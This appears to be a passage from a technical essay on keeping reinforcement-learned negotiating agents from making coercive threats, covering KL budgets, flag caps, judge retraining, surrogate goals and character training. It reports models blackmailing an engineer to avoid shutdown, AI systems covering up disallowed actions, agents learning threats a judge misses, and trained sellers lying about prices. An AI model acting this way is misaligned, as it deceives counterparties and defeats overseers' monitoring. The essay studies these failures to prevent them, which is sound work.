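A developer can limit the KL divergence between the trained agent and the untrained one. The limit restricts every kind of threat, including kinds nobody has thought of. Suppose the untrained seller makes some undetected threat in one dialogue in 1,000. Even if training used all the allowed divergence to make that threat more common, a limit of 0.1 nats would let it rise to only about 4% of dialogues. A limit of 1 nat would let it rise to about 22%, and a limit of 6.9 nats would let it rise to 100%.

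Learning to bargain also uses up the budget. If the untrained seller bargains very well in one dialogue in 100, making it do so every time takes 4.6 nats. Training could instead use those 4.6 nats to raise the undetected threat to about three quarters of dialogues. A budget is therefore most useful when undetected threats start out much rarer than the good bargaining the developer wants.

The right size for the budget also depends on the quality of the proxy, and so on the amount of data behind it. Aouad and colleagues found a simple law for this. In their analysis, the largest improvement in true quality that training can achieve grows in proportion to

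√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, K is the divergence budget in nats and the logarithm is natural. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. With little data, a larger budget brings no further improvement, and with a small budget, more data doesn't help.

The proof treats the true quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The starting policy picks answers without regard to quality, so on average it gets the mean. One half of the proof limits how much a policy within K nats of the start can gain by favouring better answers. By a standard inequality, its average gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This limit is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

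The other half concerns the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the rest, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. If a share r of all answers suits any given prompt, the policy is in effect choosing the best of about 2rM candidates. The best of n draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. It averages about 2.5σ above the mean for 100 draws and 3.9σ for 10,000, so extra data helps slowly. The resulting limit is σ√(2 log(1 + 2rM)).

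Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get near these limits. Comparing every pair among roughly √(2M) answers reveals their full ranking, and the policy can then choose the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt. When the dataset and budget are large, this method comes within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit, even with noisy labels. In practice, this means increasing K in step with log(rM). With a smaller budget, the policy improves less than it could, while a larger one lets it exploit the proxy's errors.

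To test the law, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons that it had judged. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, picked the answers that a proxy scored highest, and recorded the peak gold score across different strengths of selection. A curve in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, and about 95% to 96% when the labels were noisy, with about a third of them wrong. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve in √M explained 80% and a straight line 57%. A curve in log M did almost as well as √log M for that proxy, and slightly better with noisy labels, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

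To apply the rule to a judge of threats, one can pair each labelled threat with a legitimate dialogue and count the pair as one comparison. The budgets would then be roughly as follows:

| Labelled threats | Budget if every label is relevant to every negotiation | Budget if 1% of the labels are relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 nats | 4.6 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats | 9.2 nats |

The relevance column matters because labels from debt collection may be of little use for judging threats over shipments. In either column, a hundred times as much labelling adds 4.6 nats and raises the attainable gain by only 22% to 41%. A developer with 10,000 labels might therefore do better to find labels closer to the agent's actual negotiations than to collect a million of any kind. The figures are only a guide, since the law determines how the budget should grow but not the constant factor.

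These budgets look large enough to let rare threats become common. With 9.2 nats, training could turn an undetected threat that starts at one dialogue in 10,000 into something the seller always does. It could raise one that starts at one in a million to about 70% of dialogues, provided that training ever sampled it. The rule is designed to maximize average improvement when quality follows a bell curve, whereas a missed threat is a rare error that loses 100 points. The experiments also used no reinforcement learning or human labels. They selected or reweighted existing answers, and best-of-n selection reached about 8 nats. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods, and they note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially within a small budget. The law therefore supports the idea that a safe range exists before the peak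 and widens with more data, but a developer can't use the table to find the safe number of GRPO updates.

### A cap on flags instead of a fixed penalty

The deterrence condition depends on p and f, and a developer knows neither exactly. A small error can reverse the best policy. With a weight of 100 and no false alarms, the best policy never threatens at a detection rate of 31% but always threatens at 29%. With constrained training, the developer doesn't have to guess the weight. The developer sets a limit on flags, and training adjusts the weight until the agent stays within that limit.

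*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the general form of the problem, which is to maximize average reward while keeping average cost at or below a threshold d. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applied this to chatbots, with one model that scored helpfulness and another that scored harm. Its training alternated between updating the chatbot and updating the weight on harm, using a moving average of recent harm scores. For the seller, the second update would be

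new λ = old λ + η × (share of dialogues flagged − cap)

where η is a step size and λ never goes below zero. With a cap of 3% and a step size of 500, a batch in which the judge flags 9% of dialogues raises λ by 30. A batch with 1% lowers it by 10.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the general argument for this approach in *Position*. A fixed weight determines how much payoff an agent will give up to avoid a flag, but it doesn't directly set the flag rate. If that rate is too high, the developer has to change the weight and train again. In one of their examples, a search for the penalty that would remove half of a network's connections took seven full training runs. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights hit the target, but an adjustable weight hit it with 15 of 20 step sizes. Ramirez and colleagues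 acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight.

They also worry about accountability. Lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning, while raising a cap from 1% to 5% is plainly a decision to accept more flags. The cap's clarity seems an advantage for a company that has promised its customers an agent that doesn't threaten.

But the cap applies to flags, and the developer cares about threats. If the seller threatens in a share x of dialogues and bargains honestly in the rest, it stays within a cap of d as long as

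x ≤ (d − f)/(p − f)

With a cap of 3% and a false alarm rate of 2%, a seller can threaten in about 1% of dialogues if the judge catches 95% of its threats. If the judge catches only 10%, the seller can threaten in 12.5% of dialogues, and λ would climb to 375, the weight that the deterrence condition requires. If the judge catches 2% or fewer, the seller can threaten in every dialogue without exceeding the cap. Constrained training can therefore find the right penalty for threats that the judge catches occasionally, but it does nothing about threats that the judge flags no more often than honest bargaining.

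The cap must also be higher than the false alarm rate. Otherwise λ keeps rising until the seller avoids harmless phrases or stops negotiating, although Ramirez and colleagues point out that a weight that never stops growing is a useful sign that the agent can't meet the cap. Because the cap applies to an average, a 3% flag rate could mean 30% with the tenth of buyers who urgently need their shipments and 0% with everyone else. Separate caps for different kinds of buyer would help. An agent that meets the cap in training may still exceed it in new negotiations, but a fixed penalty has the same problem.

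Another option is to limit the payoff. Moskovitz and colleagues trained their small chatbot to bring each of its two rewards to the level at which quality had peaked, while staying as close as possible to the original model. This worked better than giving the rewards fixed weights and was more stable when they trained three times as long. A seller trained this way might aim for an average payoff of 40, which would remove the extra 30 that makes threats attractive. The right level is hard to choose. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results, and finding good ones required some access to the true measure of quality. Setting the seller's target would require knowing how much honest bargaining can earn, which varies from one negotiation to the next.

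### Retraining the judge as the agent changes

If the judge never catches a certain kind of threat, the developer has to change the judge, for example by pausing training, having people label a sample of the seller's latest dialogues, and retraining the judge on those labels. Training makes this easier, because once the seller relies on port remarks, labellers will see them constantly. At a weight of 100 and a false alarm rate of 2%, the new judge has to catch only about a third of port remarks to make them unprofitable. The developer hopes that after several rounds, the only threats left will be too rare for training to find or too obscure for buyers to understand.

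Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this kind of retraining on a chatbot with 410 million parameters. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers, and proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters were trained on its labels. In each of four rounds, they collected new labels on the latest policy's answers, trained a new proxy and optimized a policy against it. After one round, the policy's gold score collapsed below zero once its divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model stayed above zero even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth.

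The best results came from training each proxy on the labels from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from the original model each round. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. A developer who finds that a seller has learned hidden threats should probably discard it and train a new one against the improved judge.

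Retraining can also damage a judge that works. As the seller stops making open threats, its new dialogues contain fewer examples of them, and a judge retrained on those dialogues alone may stop recognizing threats it used to catch. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, observed this with small verifiers that checked whether programs for processing heart recordings stayed within time and memory limits. The language models that wrote the programs had learned to respect the limits, so their latest output contained few or no violations. The original verifiers ranked acceptable programs above unacceptable ones essentially every time. After retraining on the latest output with correct labels, one of the four verifiers did so only 76.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The other three barely changed. Adding an equal number of older programs, which still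 included violations, prevented the damage. The experiment used no large language model as a judge and no continuing reinforcement learning, but Wolf and colleagues also found that pooling old and new labels works best.

A developer may also retrain the threat judge for the wrong reason if they measure it by how well it predicts whether a negotiation went well overall. As threats disappear, the remaining bad negotiations are bad for other reasons, such as a failure to agree, so the judge's score drops even if it still detects every threat. Cieślak and Łubiński calculated this effect for a perfect check on the format of answers to mathematics problems. The check's score for predicting overall success fell from 0.92 to 0.52, close to guessing, because the model had learned the format. Retraining the verifiers of heart-recording programs to predict overall success then made them worse at their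 original task in every set-up. The developer should instead test the judge on known threats and label dialogues only for threats.

Retraining also depends on labellers who recognize the new threats. Wolf and colleagues had a gold standard that was right by definition, with indisputable limits on time and memory. If labellers mark a coercive remark about a port as legitimate, the next judge learns to accept such remarks.

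## The case for keeping the judge out of the reward

Even with a penalty in the reward, a successful shipment threat earns the seller 30 more than an even split whenever the judge misses it or nobody runs the judge. If developers retrain the judge on port remarks, the seller can still gain the same 30 with a new wording that the judge misses. On the third view, developers should reduce the agent's motive to threaten, either by arranging training so that threats earn less or by teaching the agent values that rule threats out. They would keep the judge out of training and use it to measure how often the finished agent makes threats.

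### Making threats pay less

The seller gets its 70 only if the buyer gives in. Suppose that delaying the shipment costs the seller 5, that a refusal ends the trade, and that buyers give in with probability q. A threat then earns

70q − 5(1 − q)

on average, which is below the 40 from an even split whenever q is under 0.6. A developer could let the seller practise against buyers that refuse more than 40% of threats, and threats would lose money without any judge in the reward. This works for every wording, because a threat too obscure for the practice buyer to understand earns nothing either.

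The problem arises after training, when the seller meets buyers the developer did not choose. Language models vary a lot in how they respond to threats. In preliminary tests for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, some models seemed never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats (such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas) as readily as to real ones. A seller that keeps learning from live negotiations could discover that some buyers concede to anything that sounds like a threat.

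A developer could also add a share w of the buyer's payoff to the seller's reward. If threats work 80% of the time, the seller averages 55 from threatening and the buyer averages −2, because the buyer refuses one threat in five and loses 50 each time. Honest bargaining gives each of them 40. Once w exceeds about 0.36, threatening earns the seller less reward than honest bargaining. At that weight the seller still has a reason to bargain, since each extra unit of price adds 0.64 to its reward. The simulator supplies the buyer's losses, so no model has to recognize a threat from its wording. But the method depends on some threats failing. If buyers always give in, no shipment is delayed, and the threat only moves money from buyer to seller, as hard bargaining does. Deterring threats would then require a weight of 1, and the seller would gain nothing from a higher price.

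### Surrogate goals

The most developed proposal for changing what threats do concerns their targets. In 2017 Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggested giving an agent a surrogate goal, a decoy for threats that is meaningless in itself. The owner might tell a buying agent to mind the seller burning 5 of its own money exactly as much as it minds a delayed shipment. The seller can then threaten either one at the same cost to itself:

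| What happens | Seller's payoff | Payoff of the buyer's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer gives in to either threat | 70 | 10 |
| Buyer refuses, seller delays the shipment | −5 | −50 |
| Buyer refuses, seller burns 5 | −5 | 0 |

If buyers give in 80% of the time, moving every threat to the surrogate goal raises the owner's average from −2 to 8. The seller's average is 55 either way, still well above 40. Proponents intend the seller's payoff to stay the same, and Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, lists "threatener-neutrality" as an aim of the method. One advantage over a commitment never to give in is that the threatener loses nothing. Surrogate goals therefore protect the target of a threat but do not by themselves stop an agent from making one. A seller trained on its payoff would learn to threaten just as quickly as it would without them.

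They might even make coercion harder for the judge to detect. A judge trained on ordinary threats could easily pass a message in which a seller says it will burn its own money unless it gets 70, because doing so would not hurt the buyer's owner. Yet the buying agent responds to that message as it would to a threat over the shipment.

The 2026 experiments tested whether a language model can hold a surrogate goal. GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, which the researchers corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner's business unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers sampled each model 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in. A method succeeded if the model gave in to the surrogate threat as often as the unmodified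 model gave in to the ordinary one.

They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- A three-step procedure used a separate conversation for each step. The model decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat, and then responded to the translation.
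- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, the three-step procedure came close behind, and the plain prompt did far worse. Separate conversations help because the surrogate threat never appears in the one where the model decides whether to give in. If it did, the model might reason that burnt money harms nobody and refuse more often, and the threatener would then go back to threatening what the owner cares about.

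The three-step procedure had smaller side effects than the other methods. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%, and the plain prompt changed them by a little over 5% when models reasoned before answering and by more than 10% when they did not. The plain prompt also made Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, much worse on standard capability tests, apparently because Claude refused more questions. Refusals were also a problem for the three-step procedure. GPT-3.5 declined so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

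These are old models, and newer ones would probably follow the plain prompt better. The harder problems concern the threatener, which has to believe that the agent really minds the burnt money. If the agent treats both threats alike, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one, so the owner may want the agent to resist ordinary threats slightly more. The right adjustment is hard to find because, as Baumann points out, the threatener may privately know how much each threat would hurt its reputation or provoke third parties. If the buyer gets the adjustment wrong, either the shipment will remain the better target or threats will become less profitable for the seller than before. A developer who wants fewer threats would welcome the second mistake.

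### Teaching the agent why

Changing an agent's values would prevent more coercion than changing its payoffs, since an agent that objects to coercion should avoid even threats that would work. The best evidence comes from tests in which a model can blackmail someone. In earlier Anthropic research, some models placed in fictional dilemmas blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. This blackmail is a coercive threat by the definition used here, because refusing would expose a secret that the engineer would otherwise have kept.

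Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to remove this behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4. Averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, the model misbehaved 22% of the time. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas, from which a language model had removed every case in which the assistant misbehaved. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an added instruction that made the assistant discuss its ethical reasons, and removed the instruction before training. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

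A different dataset did as well with 1/28 as much text. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around some oversight for a reasonable purpose, asks for advice, and the assistant never has to act. Training on these conversations reduced misbehaviour on the tests to about zero. Most of the effect came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no training.

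The advice data also improved the model's results on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests fixed the model's behaviour on the tests without reducing misbehaviour on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had reached a blackmail rate near zero through that kind of training, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than its successors. This suggests training negotiators on advice to a shopkeeper who wonders whether to use a customer's dependence against him, with reasons not to, since a thousand transcripts of sellers declining to mention a shipment might teach much less.

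Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gave a less hopeful account from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. By then, Anthropic had used the methods of Kutasov and colleagues on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

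The two accounts are compatible. In the May experiments, training on dilemmas close to the test failed to generalize. The experiments show that better data can do much more, but not that the improvement extends to every situation a deployed agent will meet. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is especially worrying for commercial negotiators, because a company that gives its sales agent a different name and personality might lose part of what the character training achieved.

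A bigger question is whether good character would survive training for profit. Kutasov and colleagues trained a smaller model on documents about the constitution and high-quality conversations, then trained it with reinforcement learning, and the benefits lasted. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. They say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit its reward in settings that encourage it, and bargaining for profit with a buyer whose shipment is delayed is such a setting.

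Character training slows the return of threats a good deal if it lowers the rate at which the seller makes them at the start. If the seller threatens in 22% of dialogues, 86% of GRPO's groups of eight will contain at least one threat to reinforce. At 1%, only 8% will. Getting the seller to threaten in every dialogue takes 1.5 nats of divergence in the first case and 4.6 in the second, so a limit on divergence is far more useful at the lower rate. But a run of 31,000 dialogues, like the one by Liu and colleagues, would still contain about 300 threats at a starting rate of 1%, and each successful threat would earn the seller more than an even split. Keeping threats out of training altogether would require a starting rate well below one in 31,000, which nobody could confirm with a few hundred test dialogues.

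### A judge that only measures

Whatever a developer does about the motive, somebody has to check whether it worked. A judge that has played no part in training is well placed to do this, because its errors stay roughly where they were when the developer measured them. With a detection rate p and a false alarm rate f, the share of dialogues that contain threats is

(share flagged − f) / (p − f)

If the judge flags 90% of dialogues with threats (p) and 2% of those without (f), and it flags 19.6% of a seller's dialogues overall, then the seller threatens in 20% of them. Suppose the developer then trains the seller against this judge, and the share flagged falls to 2%. With the same p and f, the formula gives a threat rate of zero. But a seller that threatens in every dialogue, in words the judge flags no more often than honest ones, would also be flagged 2% of the time. In that case training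 has lowered p from 90% to 2%, and the developer can't tell from the share flagged whether the seller has stopped threatening or learned to evade the judge.

Kutasov and colleagues raise the same concern about training on dilemmas that resemble a test. They call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. In their case, the test stopped being informative about behaviour outside it, even though no model had learned to evade a judge.

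Keeping the judge out of the reward doesn't guarantee that p stays constant. Training on profit alone might favour veiled threats, if buyers respond better to them than to blunt ones, and a judge tested on blunt threats would then miss more. Judges that read an agent's private reasoning may also have less to find, because Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity instead. Still, these changes would weaken the judge only by accident, whereas a penalty based on the judge's verdicts rewards the agent for each threat the judge misses.

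Keeping the judge out of the reward can make the agent much worse. In the earlier calculation, a seller trained against the judge with a KL multiplier of 10 averaged 24 on the gold standard. With the same multiplier and the payoff as the only reward, 74% of dialogues contain a threat, whether or not the judge catches it, and the gold standard average is about −12. The judge flags two thirds of all dialogues, and its score remains meaningful, but the agent is still far more coercive. Reserving the judge for evaluation makes sense only if something else, such as practice buyers that refuse or training in character, has already removed most of the agent's motive to threaten.

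### Choosing agents by their scores

A developer who uses the judge only to measure threats will still change the training if the judge flags too many of a seller's dialogues, and will try again until a seller passes. This is also optimization against the judge, so defenders of a penalty can fairly ask what is gained by keeping the judge out of the reward.

Using the judge only to choose among finished agents reveals much less about what it flags than putting it in the reward. In a run like that of Liu and colleagues, a judge in the reward would return about 31,000 verdicts, each carrying up to one bit of information about what it flags. Choosing one finished agent out of ten conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The choice also can't build a new kind of threat step by step, as repeated updates can, because it only picks from what other training has produced.

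Suppose a developer draws training recipes from a pool in which 50% produce sellers whose threats the judge catches, 45% produce honest sellers, and 5% produce sellers whose threats the judge misses. If the developer rejects every seller the judge catches, 10% of the remaining sellers make threats the judge misses, up from 5%. That share stays at 10% however many sellers the developer rejects, as long as each new recipe comes from the same pool.

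The result changes if the developer also chooses by profit. Among ten sellers that have passed, there is a 65% chance that at least one makes threats the judge misses. Such a seller earns 70, while honest ones earn 40, so the developer would choose it. Picking the most profitable agent that passes the judge therefore recreates the combined reward, except that it selects among whole agents instead of dialogues. A company will be tempted to do this. It would be safer to read the transcripts of any passing agent with an unusually high payoff.

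Selection by a safety score can nevertheless produce real improvement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods for ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and refine those that raised a model's scores on public safety benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets by their scores on the blackmail and sabotage tests, and the dataset that scored best also did best on the separate audit. The misbehaviour in these studies did not improve anything that the selection rewarded, whereas a seller's hidden threats raise the profit that a company would use to compare its agents.

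Both studies also relied on a measure that had not guided the choice. A developer of negotiating agents could do the same by training a second judge on different labels and running it only on the agent already chosen for release. If the second judge detects threats and the developer then tries another training recipe, that judge has also begun to guide the choice, and the developer will eventually need a third.

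## Whether training for profit teaches negotiators to coerce

A developer needs a penalty for threats only if training would otherwise produce them. In the shipment example it would, because the seller starts with a threat that pays better than an even split. Experiments on negotiators trained for profit have used more ordinary bargaining, and most measured the quality of the deals or the agents' honesty, not coercion. They are good evidence that training for profit teaches agents to mislead and to push for one-sided deals, but much weaker evidence about threats.

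### Profit and honesty

The most detailed results come from *Used Car Salesbots?*, in which Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to haggle over everyday goods such as rice and salt. In every round, the buyer and the seller each name a price and send a message at the same time. Once the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint between the two prices. Each side has a limit, the price at which it could trade on the open market instead. The agent in training receives its share of the gap between the two limits, or nothing if they don't agree.

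The researchers trained a buyer against an untrained seller, a seller against an untrained buyer, and a single model that played both roles against itself. They trained each version with GRPO and, separately, with CISPO, a related method that lets every word in a dialogue contribute to the update. GPT-5.2 then rated the agents' honesty from 0 to 4, using the dialogues and both sides' private limits. A score of 0 means the agent lied outright about its own limit, 2 means it kept quiet about the limit without misleading anyone, and 4 means it helped the other side even to its own disadvantage.

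The table shows the changes for agents trained in one role. The trained agent knew both sides' limits, while its opponent knew only a range for the trained agent's limit. A price of 0 is the seller's limit, and 1 is the buyer's.

| Trained agent | Method | Change in average price | Change in its honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
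| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

The CISPO seller pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer's average payoff fell from 0.63 of the surplus to −0.03, so it would have done better on the open market. Because the seller demanded so much, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement also fell by 28 percentage points. When neither side knew the other's limit, the trained sellers' honesty dropped even more, by 0.74 with GRPO and 0.85 with CISPO.

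Training made deception worse, but untrained models were deceptive too. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and all scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty when they knew more than their opponent. One Claude seller said it couldn't go below $2.30 for a loaf of bread it could have sold elsewhere for $1.32. These lies weren't very profitable. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played an informed seller against an uninformed copy of itself, the buyer got 70% of the surplus.

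It is also unclear how much of the trained agents' profit came from lying. The standard training runs replaced each payoff with its rank within the group. When the researchers trained a CISPO buyer on the payoffs themselves, its honesty fell by 0.18, half as much as with ranks, and it moved the price by 0.40, compared with 0.46 with ranks. With GRPO, the same change made little difference to honesty. An agent can apparently learn most of the hard bargaining with much less deception, but results from two training methods are limited evidence.

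When a single model learned both roles by playing against itself, its training as a seller moved prices two to three times as far as its training as a buyer. As a result, deals tilted towards sellers rather than settling on even splits, and more negotiations failed. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO. The total gains from trade also fell. The paper's main text gives a loss of up to 0.14 of the available surplus in self-play, but its appendix gives that figure for the jointly trained seller facing an untrained buyer, and 0.08 for self-play.

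### Polite messages with aggressive offers

In one pair of dialogues from the study, the learned aggression appears in the seller's asking price, while its language stays cooperative. A buyer wants 5 kg of salt that it could get on the open market for $6.17, and the seller could sell it elsewhere for $4.52. Before training, the buyer offers its full $6.17 at once, the seller asks for $5.50, and they trade at $5.84. After joint training with CISPO, the seller asks for $7.00 while saying it wants a "fair price that benefits both parties". They trade a round later at $6.50, which is 33 cents more than the buyer would have paid elsewhere.

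The messages in the two versions are almost the same. Both sellers talk about a fair price, and both buyers hope to find a price that suits everyone. GPT-5.2 nevertheless gave the untrained seller 2 for honesty and the trained one 0, so the lower score probably reflects the prices rather than the wording. A seller that calls $7.00 fair when it would accept $4.52 is misleading the buyer, but a reader can't tell without knowing the lower figure.

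The reward contained no judge, so the trained agents gained nothing by disguising coercion as harmless language. A more likely explanation is that better offers are easier to learn than better arguments, because the price directly affects the payoff, whereas a message helps only if it changes the other side's next price. This is still a problem for a developer who plans to check agents by reading what they write, because training can change an agent's conduct a great deal while leaving its language much the same.

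A judge of threats would be right to find none in either salt dialogue. The buyer that paid $6.50 could have refused and bought its salt for $6.17, just as it could have if the seller had never written to it. The instructions told both agents that they could always trade at their limits on the open market, so neither could make the other worse off for refusing. An agent could still have invented a threat, but GPT-5.2 rated only honesty and how readily each side believed the other, and the study does not report how often threats occurred.

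### Learning to press and persuade

Liu and colleagues closed off the route that the salt seller took. In their experiment, software checked every move by the seller against its cost and stepped in if it was about to sell at a loss. The buyer in training could not profit from that kind of mistake, so it had to find prices that the seller could sensibly accept. It went through four phases:

1. In the first 12 updates, it discovered that low opening offers raise its payoff, and its openings fell quickly.
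2. Between updates 12 and 20, its offers were so low that sellers kept refusing. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell to its lowest point, and the average reward stopped rising.
3. Between updates 20 and 30, it opened a little higher and deals recovered.
4. From update 30 to update 60, it lowered its openings again, but this time about 90% of negotiations in which a deal was possible still ended in one.

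On the test products, the trained buyer's average payoff was 0.77, compared with 0.01 for the untrained model and 0.40 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. Against a seller it had never faced, GPT-5.4, the trained buyer averaged 0.41, while the untrained buyer lost an average of 0.27.

The researchers attribute the last phase to persuasion. The trained buyer does talk more like a haggler, but there is little evidence that its words move the seller. In the cologne negotiation, the final price of $30 was the minimum the seller had named in its first reply, so patience and a low opening offer might have been enough. The buyer was bluffing when it claimed it could go no higher, but the researchers didn't count such statements or rate honesty.

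The second phase is the most relevant to coercion. By then the buyer had learned to demand a lot but had no way to make the seller agree. In this environment it could only ask for less or argue better. If it could also have held up an unrelated payment to the seller, it would have had another option when its demands failed. We can only guess whether training would have found that option, but a successful threat would probably stand out most from the rest of its group while other demands were failing.

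Liu and colleagues then tested the buyer against sellers with hostile instructions. One was told to beg for a better price, another to intimidate the buyer with insults, threats and harsh language, and a third to refuse nearly everything. The buyer had trained only against a seller with no such instructions.

| Seller's instructions | Trained buyer's average payoff | Untrained buyer's average payoff |
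|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Beg | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| Insult and threaten | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| Refuse nearly everything | 0.12 | −0.37 |

Against the threatening seller, the untrained buyer reached a deal 35% of the time and exceeded its budget in 19% of negotiations. The trained buyer reached a deal 73% of the time and almost never exceeded its budget. GPT-5.4 also did worse than the trained buyer, with a payoff of 0.13 in one of the paper's tables and 0.23 in another.

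These results concern the agent being threatened. They suggest that training for profit makes it harder to intimidate, which should make threats less profitable when both sides have had such training. But the seller in this test could do nothing worse than end the negotiation, so a buyer was right to ignore its language. If the seller really controlled the buyer's shipment, giving in would cost the buyer less than refusing, and training for profit would teach it to give in.

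### Selecting for emotional pressure

Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, searched for a profitable sequence of emotions without changing the language models. A buyer's policy contained the probabilities of moving from each of seven emotions to the next, such as from sadness to anger. The buyer's prompt included its current emotion at every turn. The method started with 20 policies, used each in negotiations, and favoured those that saved the buyer more money in fewer turns. It then combined and randomly altered the successful policies to make the next generation. In one test, the buyer's savings rose from 11% after one generation to 42% after five.

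A buyer that was always angry or disgusted often got a better price than one with no assigned emotion. Negative emotions also made negotiations more likely to break down, but the evolved policies avoided most of these failures by changing emotion during the negotiation. Using emotion this way is a form of pressure, and it worked on models with no emotional stake in the sale of a second-hand bicycle.

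The paper's most quoted examples of manipulation come from sellers. One warned, "If you cannot commit within the next 5 rounds, the price will increase." Others offered a price only to buyers who would decide immediately, or made false claims about a product's condition or demand. Only the buyers evolved, so Long and colleagues can't be quite right when they write that sellers learned these tactics through the paper's method. The sellers kept the same models throughout and received no emotional instructions, so their tactics are better evidence of how ordinary language models sell things than of what selection for profit teaches. Long and colleagues also don't report how common the tactics were.

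The warning about a price rise is hard bargaining, even though it sounds like a threat, because a buyer can walk away no worse off. It would be coercive if the seller threatened to raise the price of something the buyer was already entitled to, such as goods under an existing contract.

The buyers in the published dialogues mostly plead. One buyer, instructed to aim for $2,700 on a used car, said it had only $2,000 left after medical bills, but later paid $2,500. Because this kind of pressure relies on invented hardship, a judge trained to find threats would probably not flag it. A developer concerned about it would also need a judge trained to find deception.

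### Refusing until the other side gives way

Agents that don't use language can also put pressure on each other. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained small neural networks to divide three goods. In one experiment, two networks learned by playing against each other, with one proposing divisions and the other accepting or refusing them. The value of the goods shrank by 5% each round, and both received −1 if they never agreed.

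At first the accepting network took almost any offer, so the proposing network kept most of the value. After about 1,600 rounds of training, the accepting network began to let negotiations fail. Both rewards fell to −1, and the proposing network then started to offer more. Chang calls this a non-credible threat, which in game theory means a threat that a rational agent would not carry out because doing so would also hurt itself. The accepting network carried it out often enough for the proposing network to learn from it, and the outcome became fairer. This interpretation is tentative because the evidence is one published training curve, and a temporary breakdown in training might look much the same.

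The accepting network only withheld its agreement, which isn't coercion if we set aside the artificial penalty for failure. Refusal was its only defence against a greedy partner. If a judge misclassified firm refusals as threats, training against that judge could remove this defence and leave agents that accept any offer.

### Coercion without threatening words

Chang's accepting network refused low offers without announcing that it would. Both sides lost when it refused, and its partner adjusted. A coercive agent could work the same way by imposing some harm beyond refusal. In this tactic, known as implicit extortion, an agent harms another each time the other repeats the behavior it is trying to discourage, without stating the connection, and waits for the other to learn.

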